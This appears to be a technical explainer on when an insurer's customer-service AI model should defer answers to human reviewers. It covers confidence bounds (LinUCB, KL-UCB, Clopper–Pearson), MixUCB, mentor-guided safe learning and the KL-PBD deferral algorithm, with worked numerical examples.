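R is the scale of the noise, which is ½ for outcomes between 0 and 1. S is an upper limit on the length of θ*, and δ is the chance that the bound ever fails. The determinant det V grows as reviews accumulate. If the only feature is a constant 1, V is λ + n and √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is 1/√(λ + n), so the width again depends on the count n.

Now suppose the insurer uses two features, which measure how much a query is about baggage and how much it is about winter sports. Reviewers have checked 99 answers about lost suitcases, all at (1, 0), and λ is 1. V is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and its inverse has entries 0.01 and 1. For a question about skis an airline has lost, at (0.8, 0.6), the root term is √(0.64 × 0.01 + 0.36 × 1), or about 0.61. The last column of the table shows what happens if a reviewer then checks the answer to that question.

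| Query | Features | Root term after 99 suitcase reviews | After one more review, of the lost skis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost suitcase | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lost skis | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Resort closed by an avalanche | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The review of the lost skis also narrows the width for the avalanche question, which no reviewer has checked, but adds almost no information about suitcases. Li and colleagues note that the root term can also be read as the standard deviation of a Bayesian prediction, and that a new observation reduces the model's uncertainty (its entropy) by ½ ln(1 + xᵀV⁻¹x). By that measure, reviewing the avalanche question first would be about 70 times as informative as reviewing another suitcase question.

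The theoretical β is often too large to use without tuning. In this example, with δ = 0.05 and S = 1, it is about 2.6. The width is then 0.26 for the suitcase query and more than 1 for the other two, although no error rate can exceed 1. Li and colleagues found that their multiplier could be too conservative and suggested tuning it. The insurer doesn't need β if it only ranks queries by width, because β is the same for every query at a given moment.

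The width is also reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold. Suppose reviewers check 99 answers at (1, 0) and 99 at (0, 1). The root term for the lost skis falls to 0.1, even if the assistant gets every question that combines baggage with winter sports wrong. A linear model cannot represent that pattern, so the width does not reflect it. The usual proof also requires that errors not come in runs, as they might after a policy change. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) handles dependent errors by keeping the same matrix and adding a term to β.

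### Why the review results don't change the width

The root terms in the table would be the same if 49 of the 99 suitcase reviews had found errors, because the outcomes y appear in θ̂ but not in V. The estimated error rate for a lost suitcase is 0 with no errors and 0.49 with 49 errors, but the root term is 0.1 in both cases. β doesn't use the outcomes either, because R already allows for the noisiest case. Past outcomes can affect V only if they influence which queries the insurer sends to review.

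Other bounds do use the observed error rate. Garivier and Cappé's KL-UCB algorithm measures how poorly a true rate q would explain an observed rate p̂ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence for yes-or-no outcomes:

d(p̂, q) = p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))

The upper bound is the largest q for which n·d(p̂, q) is at most a chosen limit. With ln(2/δ) as the limit and δ = 0.05, the bound has the same confidence level as the Hoeffding width. If reviewers find 2 errors in 100 answers, the KL upper bound on the error rate is 8.3% and Hoeffding's is 15.6%, so the insurer's 10% cost threshold lies between them. If reviewers find 50 errors in 100 answers, the two bounds are almost equal, at 63.3% and 63.6%.

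The difference arises because results vary less when errors are rare. If the true error rate were 15%, finding only 2 errors in 100 answers would be very unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much variation as there would be at a 50% error rate, whatever the true rate. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) shows that ordinary UCB is the same algorithm with 2(p̂ − q)² in place of the divergence. Since the divergence is never smaller than 2(p̂ − q)², the KL bound is never looser. An operator that sorts queries into categories and expects few errors should therefore prefer the KL bound.

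### A distance from reviewed queries

The linear width is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, a common novelty score. That distance measures how far a point is from the mean of a dataset, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary little. Its square is (x − m)ᵀC⁻¹(x − m), where x is the point, m is the mean and C is the covariance matrix.

Let M be the average of the outer products xᵢxᵢᵀ over the n reviewed queries. This is the uncentered covariance matrix, which measures spread around zero instead of around the mean. V equals nM + λI. Once there are enough reviews in every direction, λ hardly matters and V is close to nM, so

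xᵀV⁻¹x ≈ xᵀM⁻¹x / n

The square of the root term is therefore a squared Mahalanobis-type distance divided by the number of reviews, n. If the features include a constant 1, it is about (1 + D²)/n, where D is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance of the other features from their mean. The approximation fails in directions with no reviews, such as winter sports in the example, because M then has no inverse and only λ keeps the width finite.

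The width differs from an ordinary novelty score because of the division by n. If a query's Mahalanobis-type distance from the reviewed data is 3, the root term is 0.3 after 100 reviews and 0.03 after 10,000 with the same mix of topics, although the distance is still 3.

An accepted answer adds nothing to V, because nobody has checked it. The assistant could answer 50,000 questions about ferry cancellations without review, and the next one would have as wide an interval as the first. The linear bonus thus measures how novel a query is relative to the data that have feedback. A query can be novel in this sense even if the language model's training data contained thousands like it.

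### Embeddings, neural networks and ensembles

For an assistant, x is usually an embedding, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts a text. An insurer that runs its own model can take x from the network's last hidden layer. One that rents a model can use a separate embedding model. Either insurer can embed the query alone or with the draft. Including the draft lets the estimated error rate differ between "you are covered" and "you are not covered" as answers to the same question. The insurer should scale all vectors to the same length, since doubling x doubles its width.

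Embeddings often have a thousand or more dimensions, too many for a small number of reviews to cover. After 500 reviews, a 1,000-dimensional embedding still has at least 500 directions that no reviewed query has covered, so most new queries will look novel. Compressing the embedding to a few dozen dimensions makes the width more informative early on, but may discard the detail that separates easy questions from hard ones. The width can only reflect differences that the embedding captures, and testing must show whether errors become more common as distance increases.

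*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) describes earlier "neural-linear" methods, which train a network to predict rewards and apply a linear bandit to its last hidden layer. The paper's own algorithm, NeuralUCB, uses the whole network. It replaces x in the width formula with the gradient of the network's prediction, a list of how much the prediction would change with a slight change in each parameter. If two queries have similar gradients, training on one also changes the prediction for the other, so reviewing one reduces the width for both.

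In both methods, review results can affect the width because they change the network that produces the features. But a high error rate does not in itself increase the width.

NeuralUCB's guarantee requires extremely wide networks. One step of the proof needs a width that grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds requires at least 16 times as many units per layer. Even for a small network with 10,000 parameters, the matrix has 100 million entries. *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (2022) calls the added computation prohibitive and instead proposes exploring by adding random noise to the rewards used to train the network.

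The insurer could also avoid the matrix by training an ensemble of ten error predictors on different random samples of its reviewed answers and using the spread of their predictions as the width. The predictors should mostly agree where there are many reviews, but they can also agree where there are none. If ten linear predictors learn from the 99 suitcase reviews with the regularization above, all ten give the winter-sports feature a weight of exactly zero. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty about the avalanche question, for which the formula gives the widest interval. To prevent this, the predictors need different random starting weights that training does not erase.

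A more general approach is to take every function that still fits the data and measure the gap between their highest and lowest predictions for a query. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to decide when to ask an expert.

### Using the width to request labels

Researchers had already used such measures to decide when to ask for a correct answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that may answer "I don't know", after which it observes the correct output, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every other answer it gives must be accurate to within ε. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit, even if an adversary chooses the questions.

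"Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning" opens with the example of a program that repeatedly crosses a network of roads. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three features. After one trip along the middle route, the program has observed that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with (0, 1, 1) must therefore cost 2, but one with (0, 0, 1) could cost anything. Ordinary regression might set every weight to 1. The program would then estimate the top route at 14 and keep taking the middle one at 13 forever, although the top route actually costs 12. A "knows what it knows" learner marks the cost of (0, 0, 1) as unknown, which gives the program a reason to try the top route.

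If the list of possible rules is finite and observations have no noise, the learner can answer when all the rules that fit past observations agree, and ask when they don't. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who always prevents them. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each answer the owner asks for rules out at least one pair, so the owner needs fewer than 90.

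However, avoiding mistakes altogether can require a very large number of labels. For rules of the form "true only if all of these conditions hold", a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes while learning a rule over n conditions, but one that is not allowed to guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million labels. The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers.

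The wiki article *Reliable prediction* proposes this kind of learning for systems that predict how humans would answer. Such a system would make predictions where it is reliable and collect human answers elsewhere. The article also warns that learners that can choose their own questions may pick "weird" ones instead of informative ones. An insurer that reviews only real customer queries partly avoids this problem, but a garbled message could still have a very large width.

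Selective sampling also takes the predicted answer into account. *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) describes a learner that predicts one of two labels for each case and can request the correct one from a teacher. The learner estimates a margin between −1 and 1, where 0 means that both labels are equally likely. It requests the label only if the size of the estimated margin is at most θ, which is the root term multiplied by a slowly growing factor. If the estimated margin is 0.5, it requests the label when θ is 0.6 but not when θ is 0.3. Only cases with requested labels enter the matrix. Along directions with past requests, xᵀV⁻¹x tends to shrink as one over the number of requests. A case outside those directions has a large θ, so the learner is more likely to request its label.

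As with LinUCB, the constants that guarantee this result are conservative. With δ = 0.05, the learner makes about 340 requests for a case that always recurs with identical features and the same label before it first skips one.

The rule can also waste labels on cases that are close to a coin flip. Their estimated margin stays near zero, so the learner keeps requesting labels no matter how many it already has. The ambiguous question from the customer with two insured trips could be such a case. Dekel and colleagues' limit on the number of requests therefore includes a separate allowance for these cases. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) lets the learner abstain on uncertain cases at a controlled penalty. This can reduce the number of labels needed exponentially, without the assumption that near-coin-flip cases are rare. Zhu also extends the method to neural networks.

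## Deferring on the width or on the upper bound on error

Once the insurer has an estimated error rate and a confidence width for each type of query, it can defer a query if the width is large, if the estimate is large, or if their sum, the upper bound on error, is large. These three rules can lead to different decisions.

### The same queries under three rules

Suppose reviewers have checked 400 answers about delayed baggage and found 120 wrong, 400 about changes of address and found 4 wrong, and 10 about travelling with pets and found none wrong. The insurer uses the 95% Hoeffding width. It could defer when the width is above 0.2, when the estimated error rate is above 10% (the threshold from its cost ratio), or when the upper bound on the error rate is above 10%.

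| Query type | Errors found | Estimated error rate | Width | Upper bound on error | Rules that defer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delayed baggage | 120 of 400 | 30% | 0.07 | 37% | Estimate, upper bound |
| B: travel with pets | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.43 | 43% | Width, upper bound |
| C: change of address | 4 of 400 | 1% | 0.07 | 8% | None |

The width rule releases the baggage answers, although almost a third of them are wrong. Releasing a baggage answer costs $12 on average, while a review by someone who makes no mistakes costs $4. Further reviews can't change the decision, because they only reduce the width. The rule would also start releasing pet answers after 47 reviews, whatever those reviews found.

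The estimate rule stops sending pet answers to reviewers after ten reviews find no errors. If 20% of pet answers are wrong, ten reviews still have an 11% chance of finding no errors. Once the insurer stops reviewing these answers, its estimate stays at zero. If bad luck had made the estimate too high instead, the reviews would have continued and corrected it. With selective feedback, the estimates that stay wrong are therefore mostly too low.

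The upper-bound rule defers both types. It releases pet answers only after 185 reviews without an error if the insurer uses the Hoeffding bound, or 36 if it uses the KL bound.

This caution loses money if the error rate is low. If only 2% of pet answers are wrong, a review saves 80 cents on average and costs $4, so 36 reviews lose about $115. But if 20% are wrong, releasing 10,000 of them loses $40,000 compared with reviewing them all. The upper bound is therefore most useful for types of query that will come up often. If a type will come up only a few more times, the insurer has little use for what it would learn from the reviews and could go by its best estimate of the error rate. That estimate should draw on error rates for similar questions, and shouldn't be zero after ten reviews without an error.

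The upper bound is less suitable for ranking queries when reviewers are short of time. The Hoeffding bound ranks pet questions (43%) above baggage questions (37%), but the KL bound ranks baggage (36%) above pets (31%). Reviewing 100 baggage answers would find about 30 errors, while reviewing 100 pet answers might find none and would mostly improve later decisions. The insurer should decide how many of its 500 daily reviews to use for correcting today's answers and how many for improving later decisions, rather than let the choice of formula determine the split.

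### Optimism about actions, caution about answers

An upper-confidence-bound algorithm adds the width to an action's estimated reward. If reward is the chance of being right, this is the same as subtracting the width from the estimated error rate. The lower end of the interval for pet questions is zero, so the algorithm would assign those answers an error rate of zero and release them.

Optimism works for the insurer's help pages because the website records the result of every choice, so a bad guess does little harm and gets corrected. If the assistant releases a wrong answer, the insurer usually doesn't find out, and the interval stays as wide as before. Adding the width to the error rate makes a review more likely where data are scarce, so it has the same effect on learning as the bonus does for the help pages.

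Some algorithms use both ends of the interval. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), every action has a reward and a cost, and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within a fixed limit. Suppose customers may like a new style of reply, but the upper bound on its error rate is 12% and the insurer's limit is 10%. If the alternative is a human reply that is always right, the algorithm could use the new style for at most five queries in six. The algorithm in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) instead estimates both rewards and costs optimistically, and adds caution through a running penalty. It can exceed the limit in early rounds, before it has learned the costs.

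Optimism has no benefit when the dataset is fixed, because choosing an uncertain option adds no data. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (2023) therefore chooses a policy by minimizing an upper confidence bound on its risk.

Optimism can still help in deciding whether to consult a person. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that asks an expert for an answer and then corrects it. For example, a forecaster whose temperature forecasts are always a few degrees too high becomes valuable only once the system has learned to subtract the bias. Early losses come partly from the unfinished correction, so a system that judges the forecaster by those losses stops asking and never learns the correction. The paper's algorithm therefore adds a bonus for asking whenever the expert's corrected error could still be low.

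On four test streams, this approach had lower total costs, including the experts' fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. But Montreuil and colleagues' system receives the true outcome in every round, even when it doesn't consult anyone, much as a weather service eventually sees the actual temperature. The insurer rarely learns whether an unreviewed answer was right.

### Upper bounds for a group of answers

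The upper-bound rule can also set a single threshold for all queries. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) start with questions whose correct answers they know. For each possible threshold on an uncertainty score, they count the answers the system would accept and the errors among them. They then compute an upper bound on the error rate of the accepted answers and choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below a target.

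One study compares the Hoeffding bound with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate at which there would still be a specified small chance, such as 5%, of seeing as few errors as the sample contained. The choice of bound matters most when the target error rate is low. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 8.8% of the time when it answered every question. With a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound yielded no acceptable threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data. The Clopper–Pearson bound yielded one in every split, and the system accepted 62% of answers on average, of which 4.0% were wrong. With a 10% target the difference nearly disappeared, and the system accepted 97% of answers with the Hoeffding bound and 99.9% with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

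Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem accounts for this by dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds, but they did not do this in their experiments. For Vicuna-13B on a set of common-sense questions, the Clopper–Pearson bound met the 5% target in only 14 of the 100 splits, and in those 14 the error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%. When a bound rarely meets the target, the samples on which it does are likely to be unusually favorable.

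The estimated error rate and its upper bound can lead to opposite decisions about a whole model. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small models to state their confidence and used 200 questions from each of two datasets to set thresholds. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.2% of the test questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a 10% limit on errors, a rule based on the estimate would probably have let it answer every question. But none of the 22 combinations of model and dataset passed the upper-bound test at that limit, and only three passed at 20%.

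The reason is mostly the sample size. Sixteen errors in 200 answers, or 8%, give a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 12%. To get the bound below 10%, a model could make at most 12 errors, and fewer after the correction for testing several thresholds. Even a model that makes no errors needs 299 answers before the bound falls below 1%.

These bounds hold only if future questions resemble the ones in the sample. Shen applied thresholds that met a 20% limit on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points when their stated confidence had not been recalibrated.

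A bound on the group's error rate also doesn't limit the error rate for each kind of query in it. Suppose 475 of the insurer's 9,500 accepted answers are wrong, which is 5%. The 9,500 could include 200 answers about ferry cancellations, 80 of them wrong. The group would meet a 5% limit even though 40% of the ferry answers were wrong.

### How MixUCB decides when to ask

MixUCB, the algorithm by Su and colleagues, applies the width rule to a system that chooses among several actions. Suppose the insurer's software can respond to a claim by paying at once, asking for documents or closing the case. The reward is 1 if the claim ends without a complaint and 0 otherwise. For each action, the algorithm finds the highest and lowest expected rewards that are consistent with past data:

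| Action | Lowest reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Ask for documents | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Close the case | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The algorithm first picks the optimistic action, the one whose interval has the highest upper end, which here is paying at once. If that interval is at least as wide as a chosen query threshold Δ, the algorithm asks an expert and takes the expert's action. Otherwise it takes its own action and observes the reward. The interval for paying at once is 0.50 wide, so with Δ = 0.3 the algorithm asks. The interval for requesting documents is only 0.20 wide, but that doesn't change the decision, because the algorithm checks only the width of the optimistic action's interval.

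Suppose later data narrow the interval for paying at once to between 0.60 and 0.70. The interval for asking for documents then has the highest upper end, 0.75, and its width of 0.20 is below Δ, so the software asks the customer for documents without consulting anyone.

Asking for documents can't be more than 0.20 worse than the best available action, because its expected reward is at least 0.55 and no action's expected reward is above 0.75, the highest upper end of any interval. By the same argument, whenever MixUCB acts on its own, its action is less than Δ worse than the best one. These bounds hold as long as the intervals contain the true expected rewards.

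But the best available action can still be a bad one. Suppose a customer's claim involves a dispute between two insurers, and all three actions almost always lead to a complaint. After enough such claims, the reward intervals might all lie between 0.02 and 0.10. The width is then at most 0.08, so MixUCB acts without asking, although its action fails at least 90% of the time. The baggage answers had the same problem. To limit errors, the insurer also needs a condition on the lower end of the reward interval. Requiring it to be at least 0.9, for example, is equivalent to requiring an upper bound on error of at most 10%.

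### What the expert reveals, and how often MixUCB asks

Su and colleagues consider three kinds of expert feedback. With type I, the algorithm observes only which action the expert takes, as when a doctor takes over a patient's care and the system never learns the outcome. With type II, it also observes the reward of that action. With type III, the expert predicts the reward of every action, which gives the most information but takes the most effort.

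For types I and II, the algorithm infers rewards from the expert's choices by assuming that the expert picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(αf), where f is the action's expected reward and α measures the expert's reliability. Suppose two actions have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. An expert with α = 10 picks the better one 95% of the time, while an expert with α = 1 picks it only 57% of the time. If α is zero, the choices are random, so the algorithm can't learn anything about the rewards from them.

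The algorithm uses only reward functions that are consistent with both the rewards it has observed and the expert's choices. Su and colleagues point out that the algorithm must learn from the expert's actions, because otherwise the interval might never shrink and the queries might never stop.

They prove that the number of queries is at most 10βd/Δ², where d is the number of features and β ≥ 1 sets the size of the confidence sets. The proof starts from the fact that if an interval at least Δ wide contains the true reward, one of its ends is at least Δ/2 from that reward. A result from *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) limits how often this can happen. Intuitively, a reward function stays in a confidence set only while its squared differences from the best fit add up to no more than β. Each error of Δ/2 adds Δ²/4, so about 4β/Δ² such errors in one direction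 are enough to rule the function out, and there are d directions.

Halving Δ therefore allows four times as many queries. With 30 features and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 30,000 queries even if β is only 1, which is 60 days of the insurer's review capacity. With Δ = 0.05, it is 240 days. In practice the limit would be higher, because β grows with the number of features and the logarithm of the number of decisions. These are worst-case limits, though, and actual use may need far fewer queries.

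If safety doesn't determine Δ, the operator can choose it to minimize regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Let c be the average loss from following the expert instead of taking the best action, and let T be the number of decisions, or horizon. The expert's mistakes add about c times the number of queries to the regret, and this product is proportional to cd²/Δ², ignoring logarithms. The algorithm's own mistakes add at most ΔT. The sum is smallest when Δ is proportional to the cube root of d²c/T.

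Δ should therefore be higher when the expert is noisier or there are more features, and lower when the horizon is longer. Doubling c raises Δ by 26%, and doubling the number of features raises it by 59%. With eight times as many decisions, Δ should be half as large, because the algorithm has more time to benefit from what it learns. c can include the cost of the expert's time, so Δ should also be higher when reviewers are expensive.

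With this choice of Δ, the regret bound is no worse than that of LinUCB, which never asks the expert, if c is at most on the order of d/√T. Ignoring constants, the limit on c with 30 features is 0.3 for 10,000 decisions and 0.03 for a million. The limit shrinks with more decisions because LinUCB's average loss falls as it learns, while the expert's stays the same.

### Results with simulated experts

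Su and colleagues tested MixUCB on four sets of decisions, for about 300 steps each. In the synthetic data, the expected rewards of three actions depended linearly on two features. The expert for types I and II had α = 1, so it often chose badly. With Δ = 0.75, MixUCB stopped querying the expert after about 100 steps with type I feedback and after fewer than 30 with types II and III.

MixUCB's total reward was higher than LinUCB's with type III feedback, but lower with types I and II because MixUCB had followed a noisy expert. But when it acted on its own, it never had the very low or negative average rewards that LinUCB had while exploring. The rewards from its own actions eventually reached about the same level with all three types of feedback, so it learned good actions even from a poor expert.

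The other tests used real data. In the robot-feeding task, the algorithm received an image of a piece of food, compressed to five numbers, and chose one of six angles for picking it up. In the heart disease task, it decided whether a patient was ill from 13 attributes that the researchers had compressed to six. In MedNIST, it sorted small medical images into six classes, such as chest scans and images of hands. All three versions deferred to a human often at the start and gradually stopped. Type I deferred the most and type III the least. Performance was briefly unstable when the algorithm started working alone, but it settled within 100 steps.

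On these datasets, rewards were not a linear function of the features. Su and colleagues compared two linear models that had access to all the data in advance, one trained to predict rewards and one to pick the best action. On MedNIST, the first earned 10% as much reward as the second. LinUCB and type III feedback rely on predicting rewards, and both did worse than types I and II. The extra information from the expert in type III feedback made the result worse because the algorithm fitted it to the wrong kind of model. The guarantee about Δ also fails here, since a narrow interval need not contain the true reward.

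Total reward can also give the algorithm too much credit. In the heart disease and MedNIST tests, the expert always gave the correct label under feedback types I and II. On heart disease, MixUCB with type I feedback earned more than the best linear classifier chosen with hindsight, partly because every query gave it a correct diagnosis. The MedNIST test used only 120 images over about 300 steps, so many images must have appeared more than once. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the algorithm handles new queries.

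### When a mistake can't be repaired

MixUCB may take an action slightly worse than the best one any number of times. This is a problem if an error can cause irreparable harm. For example, an agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent never observes how dangerous its actions were. Its performance is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for both total regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows.

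The mentor need not be optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) had already described a Bayesian agent that lets such a mentor guide its exploration. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead assume "local generalization", meaning that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is almost as safe for a similar one. The possible loss is at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs.

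They first prove that this isn't enough. If an agent's share of queries approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To see why, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and there are two possible actions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the greatest danger in the middle of the section. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others.

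Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the agent can only guess in them. It chooses the dangerous action about 450,000 times. If L is 1, each such choice adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, but over all of them the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the safe action in every section has no risk.

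The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a sufficiently simple rule. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class of rules can assign yes and no in every combination. The class "pay if the claim is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule pays a larger claim and refuses a smaller one. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs are "smooth", meaning they aren't too concentrated in a small region. If an adversary can choose each exact input, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of how hard the rules are to learn one case at a time.

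Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the query rate approach zero under either condition. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each possible mentor rule. On some randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of rules that would have given a different action. On other steps, it picks a rule at random according to the weights. It takes the action that rule recommends if the mentor has chosen the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise it queries the mentor.

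The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. For example, if inputs have one dimension and the agent plans for a million steps, then under the formulas, the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and acts alone only if a similar input is within a distance of 0.0001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001L, for a total of at most about 0.01L. With a longer horizon, it would use a smaller distance and ask on a smaller share of steps.

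### Whether an assistant meets the conditions

With more dimensions, the guarantee requires the agent to ask for help far more often. For a million steps and inputs with ten dimensions, the agent asks at random on 72% of steps under the same formulas. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a different combination of parts that lowers this to 53%, with a slightly weaker bound on regret. In one dimension, the method lowers it from 10% to 3%. The insurer can review only 5% of its queries, and embeddings usually have far more than ten dimensions. The theorems prove that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but they don't give a practical review schedule for an assistant.

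The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee to agents whose actions change what happens next. In its basic example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't ask can't tell which is which until it is too late. But the insurer can correct most of its decisions later, such as refunds. For ordinary losses that add up, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove a similar guarantee that the agent's total loss compared with the mentor's also approaches zero.

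The mentor must be available at every step and follow a fixed policy. It must also be very reliable, because the agent is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor. Suppose a human reviewer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a catastrophic error at each step. Over a million steps, the reviewer would almost certainly miss at least one, so a guarantee of doing almost as well would mean little. If several reviewers interpret a policy differently, or the insurer changes the policy, the agent also has no fixed rule to learn.

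The agent must be given a class of simple rules that includes the mentor's. This may be realistic for a decision such as whether to pay a claim below a certain amount, but it is much less realistic for free-form replies, where the number of possible answers has no clear limit. The smoothness condition can fail when an airline collapses and thousands of customers send almost the same question on one day.

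Local generalization may be the hardest condition to meet. "My flight was cancelled" and "I cancelled my flight" are worded similarly, so an embedding could place them close together, but only one of the customers may be covered. If the mentor approved the first claim, the distance check would let the agent approve the second. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without local generalization, the agent fails even when the mentor's rule is simple and the inputs are spread evenly.

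Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray grows from 3 mm to 3.1 mm. They respond that a good encoding would not treat the two spots as similar, and that the agent doesn't need the encoding, only the distance to the nearest relevant input. But a distance that reflects the jump in risk already contains much of the knowledge the agent is supposed to get from the mentor.

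Both papers suggest that detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier than building such an encoding, and the 2024 paper proposes using existing novelty detectors. One example is Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats inputs that fall outside it as novel. *YRC-Bench* (2025) includes Deep SVDD among its methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. However, the benchmark measures novelty relative to the agent's training data, while the theorems require the distance to inputs the mentor has dealt with.

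## Learning from reviewed answers when reviewers are few

The mentor in these theorems is available at every step, but the insurer's reviewers can check only one query in 20. Their reviews are also the insurer's only evidence of how often the assistant is wrong. The insurer gives up a chance to improve its estimates whenever it releases an answer without review, but sending an answer to a reviewer may make other customers wait.

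### How a lucky start can hide a high error rate

Suppose the assistant gets 20% of questions about damage to rental cars wrong, but the insurer doesn't know this. The insurer reviews the first five answers of any new type, then keeps reviewing as long as more than 10% of the checked answers are wrong, a threshold that comes from its cost ratio. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Run | Reviews 1–5 | Reviews 6–10 | Observed error rate | Later answers |
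|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All right | None | 0% | Released |
| B | Second one wrong | All right | 10% | Released |
| C | Third one wrong | Eighth one wrong | 20% | Reviewed |

The assistant is equally unreliable in all three runs, but after runs A and B, about 200 of the next 1,000 rental-car answers go out wrong while the insurer's records still show an error rate of 0% or 10%. The chance that the first five answers are all right, as in run A, is 33%. The observed rate can also fall to 10% as reviews continue, so the chance that the insurer stops reviewing at some point is about 50%.

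Saketos and colleagues measured how much this kind of luck matters. They ran a greedy algorithm, which takes the observed accuracy at face value, 100 times on each of nine combinations of language model and question set. In every combination, runs that deferred fewer queries tended to have higher total losses, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. The widest contrast they describe was for the model Qwen2.5-0.5B on NuminaMath, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Across 100,000 queries, one run's total loss was 11 higher than the best policy's and another's was 10,658 higher, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

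The insurer could solve this problem by auditing a random sample of its released answers. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm instead assumes that the assistant is unreliable until reviews rule this out.

### A pessimistic estimate for each level of agreement

The algorithm, KL-PBD (PBD stands for "pessimistic Bellman deferral"), sorts queries into levels by sample agreement. If the model answers each question 20 times, there are 21 levels, one for each number of matching answers from 1 to 20 and one for questions on which no reply contains a usable answer. The algorithm doesn't use the text of the question or the answer. It learns the accuracy at each level separately and doesn't assume that higher agreement means higher accuracy.

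For each level, KL-PBD calculates the lowest accuracy that past reviews still allow. If reviewers have checked N answers and found a share ĥ of them right, this lower bound is the smallest q for which

N·d(ĥ, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the KL-UCB bound, and T is the expected number of queries. One minus the lower bound on accuracy is an upper bound on error, so this rule is a version of the upper-bound rule with a wider margin. With T = 100,000, the right-hand side is about 14, compared with 3.7 for the 95% bound used earlier.

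Before the first review, the lower bound on accuracy is zero at every level, which favors deferral. If the first 20 reviews at some level find no errors, the bound there rises to 50%. It reaches 75% after 49 reviews without an error and 87% after 100. If a review costs a quarter as much as an error and reviewers finish each one immediately, the threshold is 75%, so KL-PBD would release the 50th answer at this level.

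### Why the threshold falls as the queue grows

Reviewers don't finish immediately, so KL-PBD also counts the cost of waiting. Let M(b) be the cost of deferring one more query when b queries are already in the queue. It is the cost of the review itself plus the expected increase in all later costs. The system defers an answer if the lower bound on its accuracy is below

1 − M(b)/L

where L is again the cost of a wrong answer. If nobody has to wait, M(b) is simply the review cost, and this is the fixed threshold from the cost rule.

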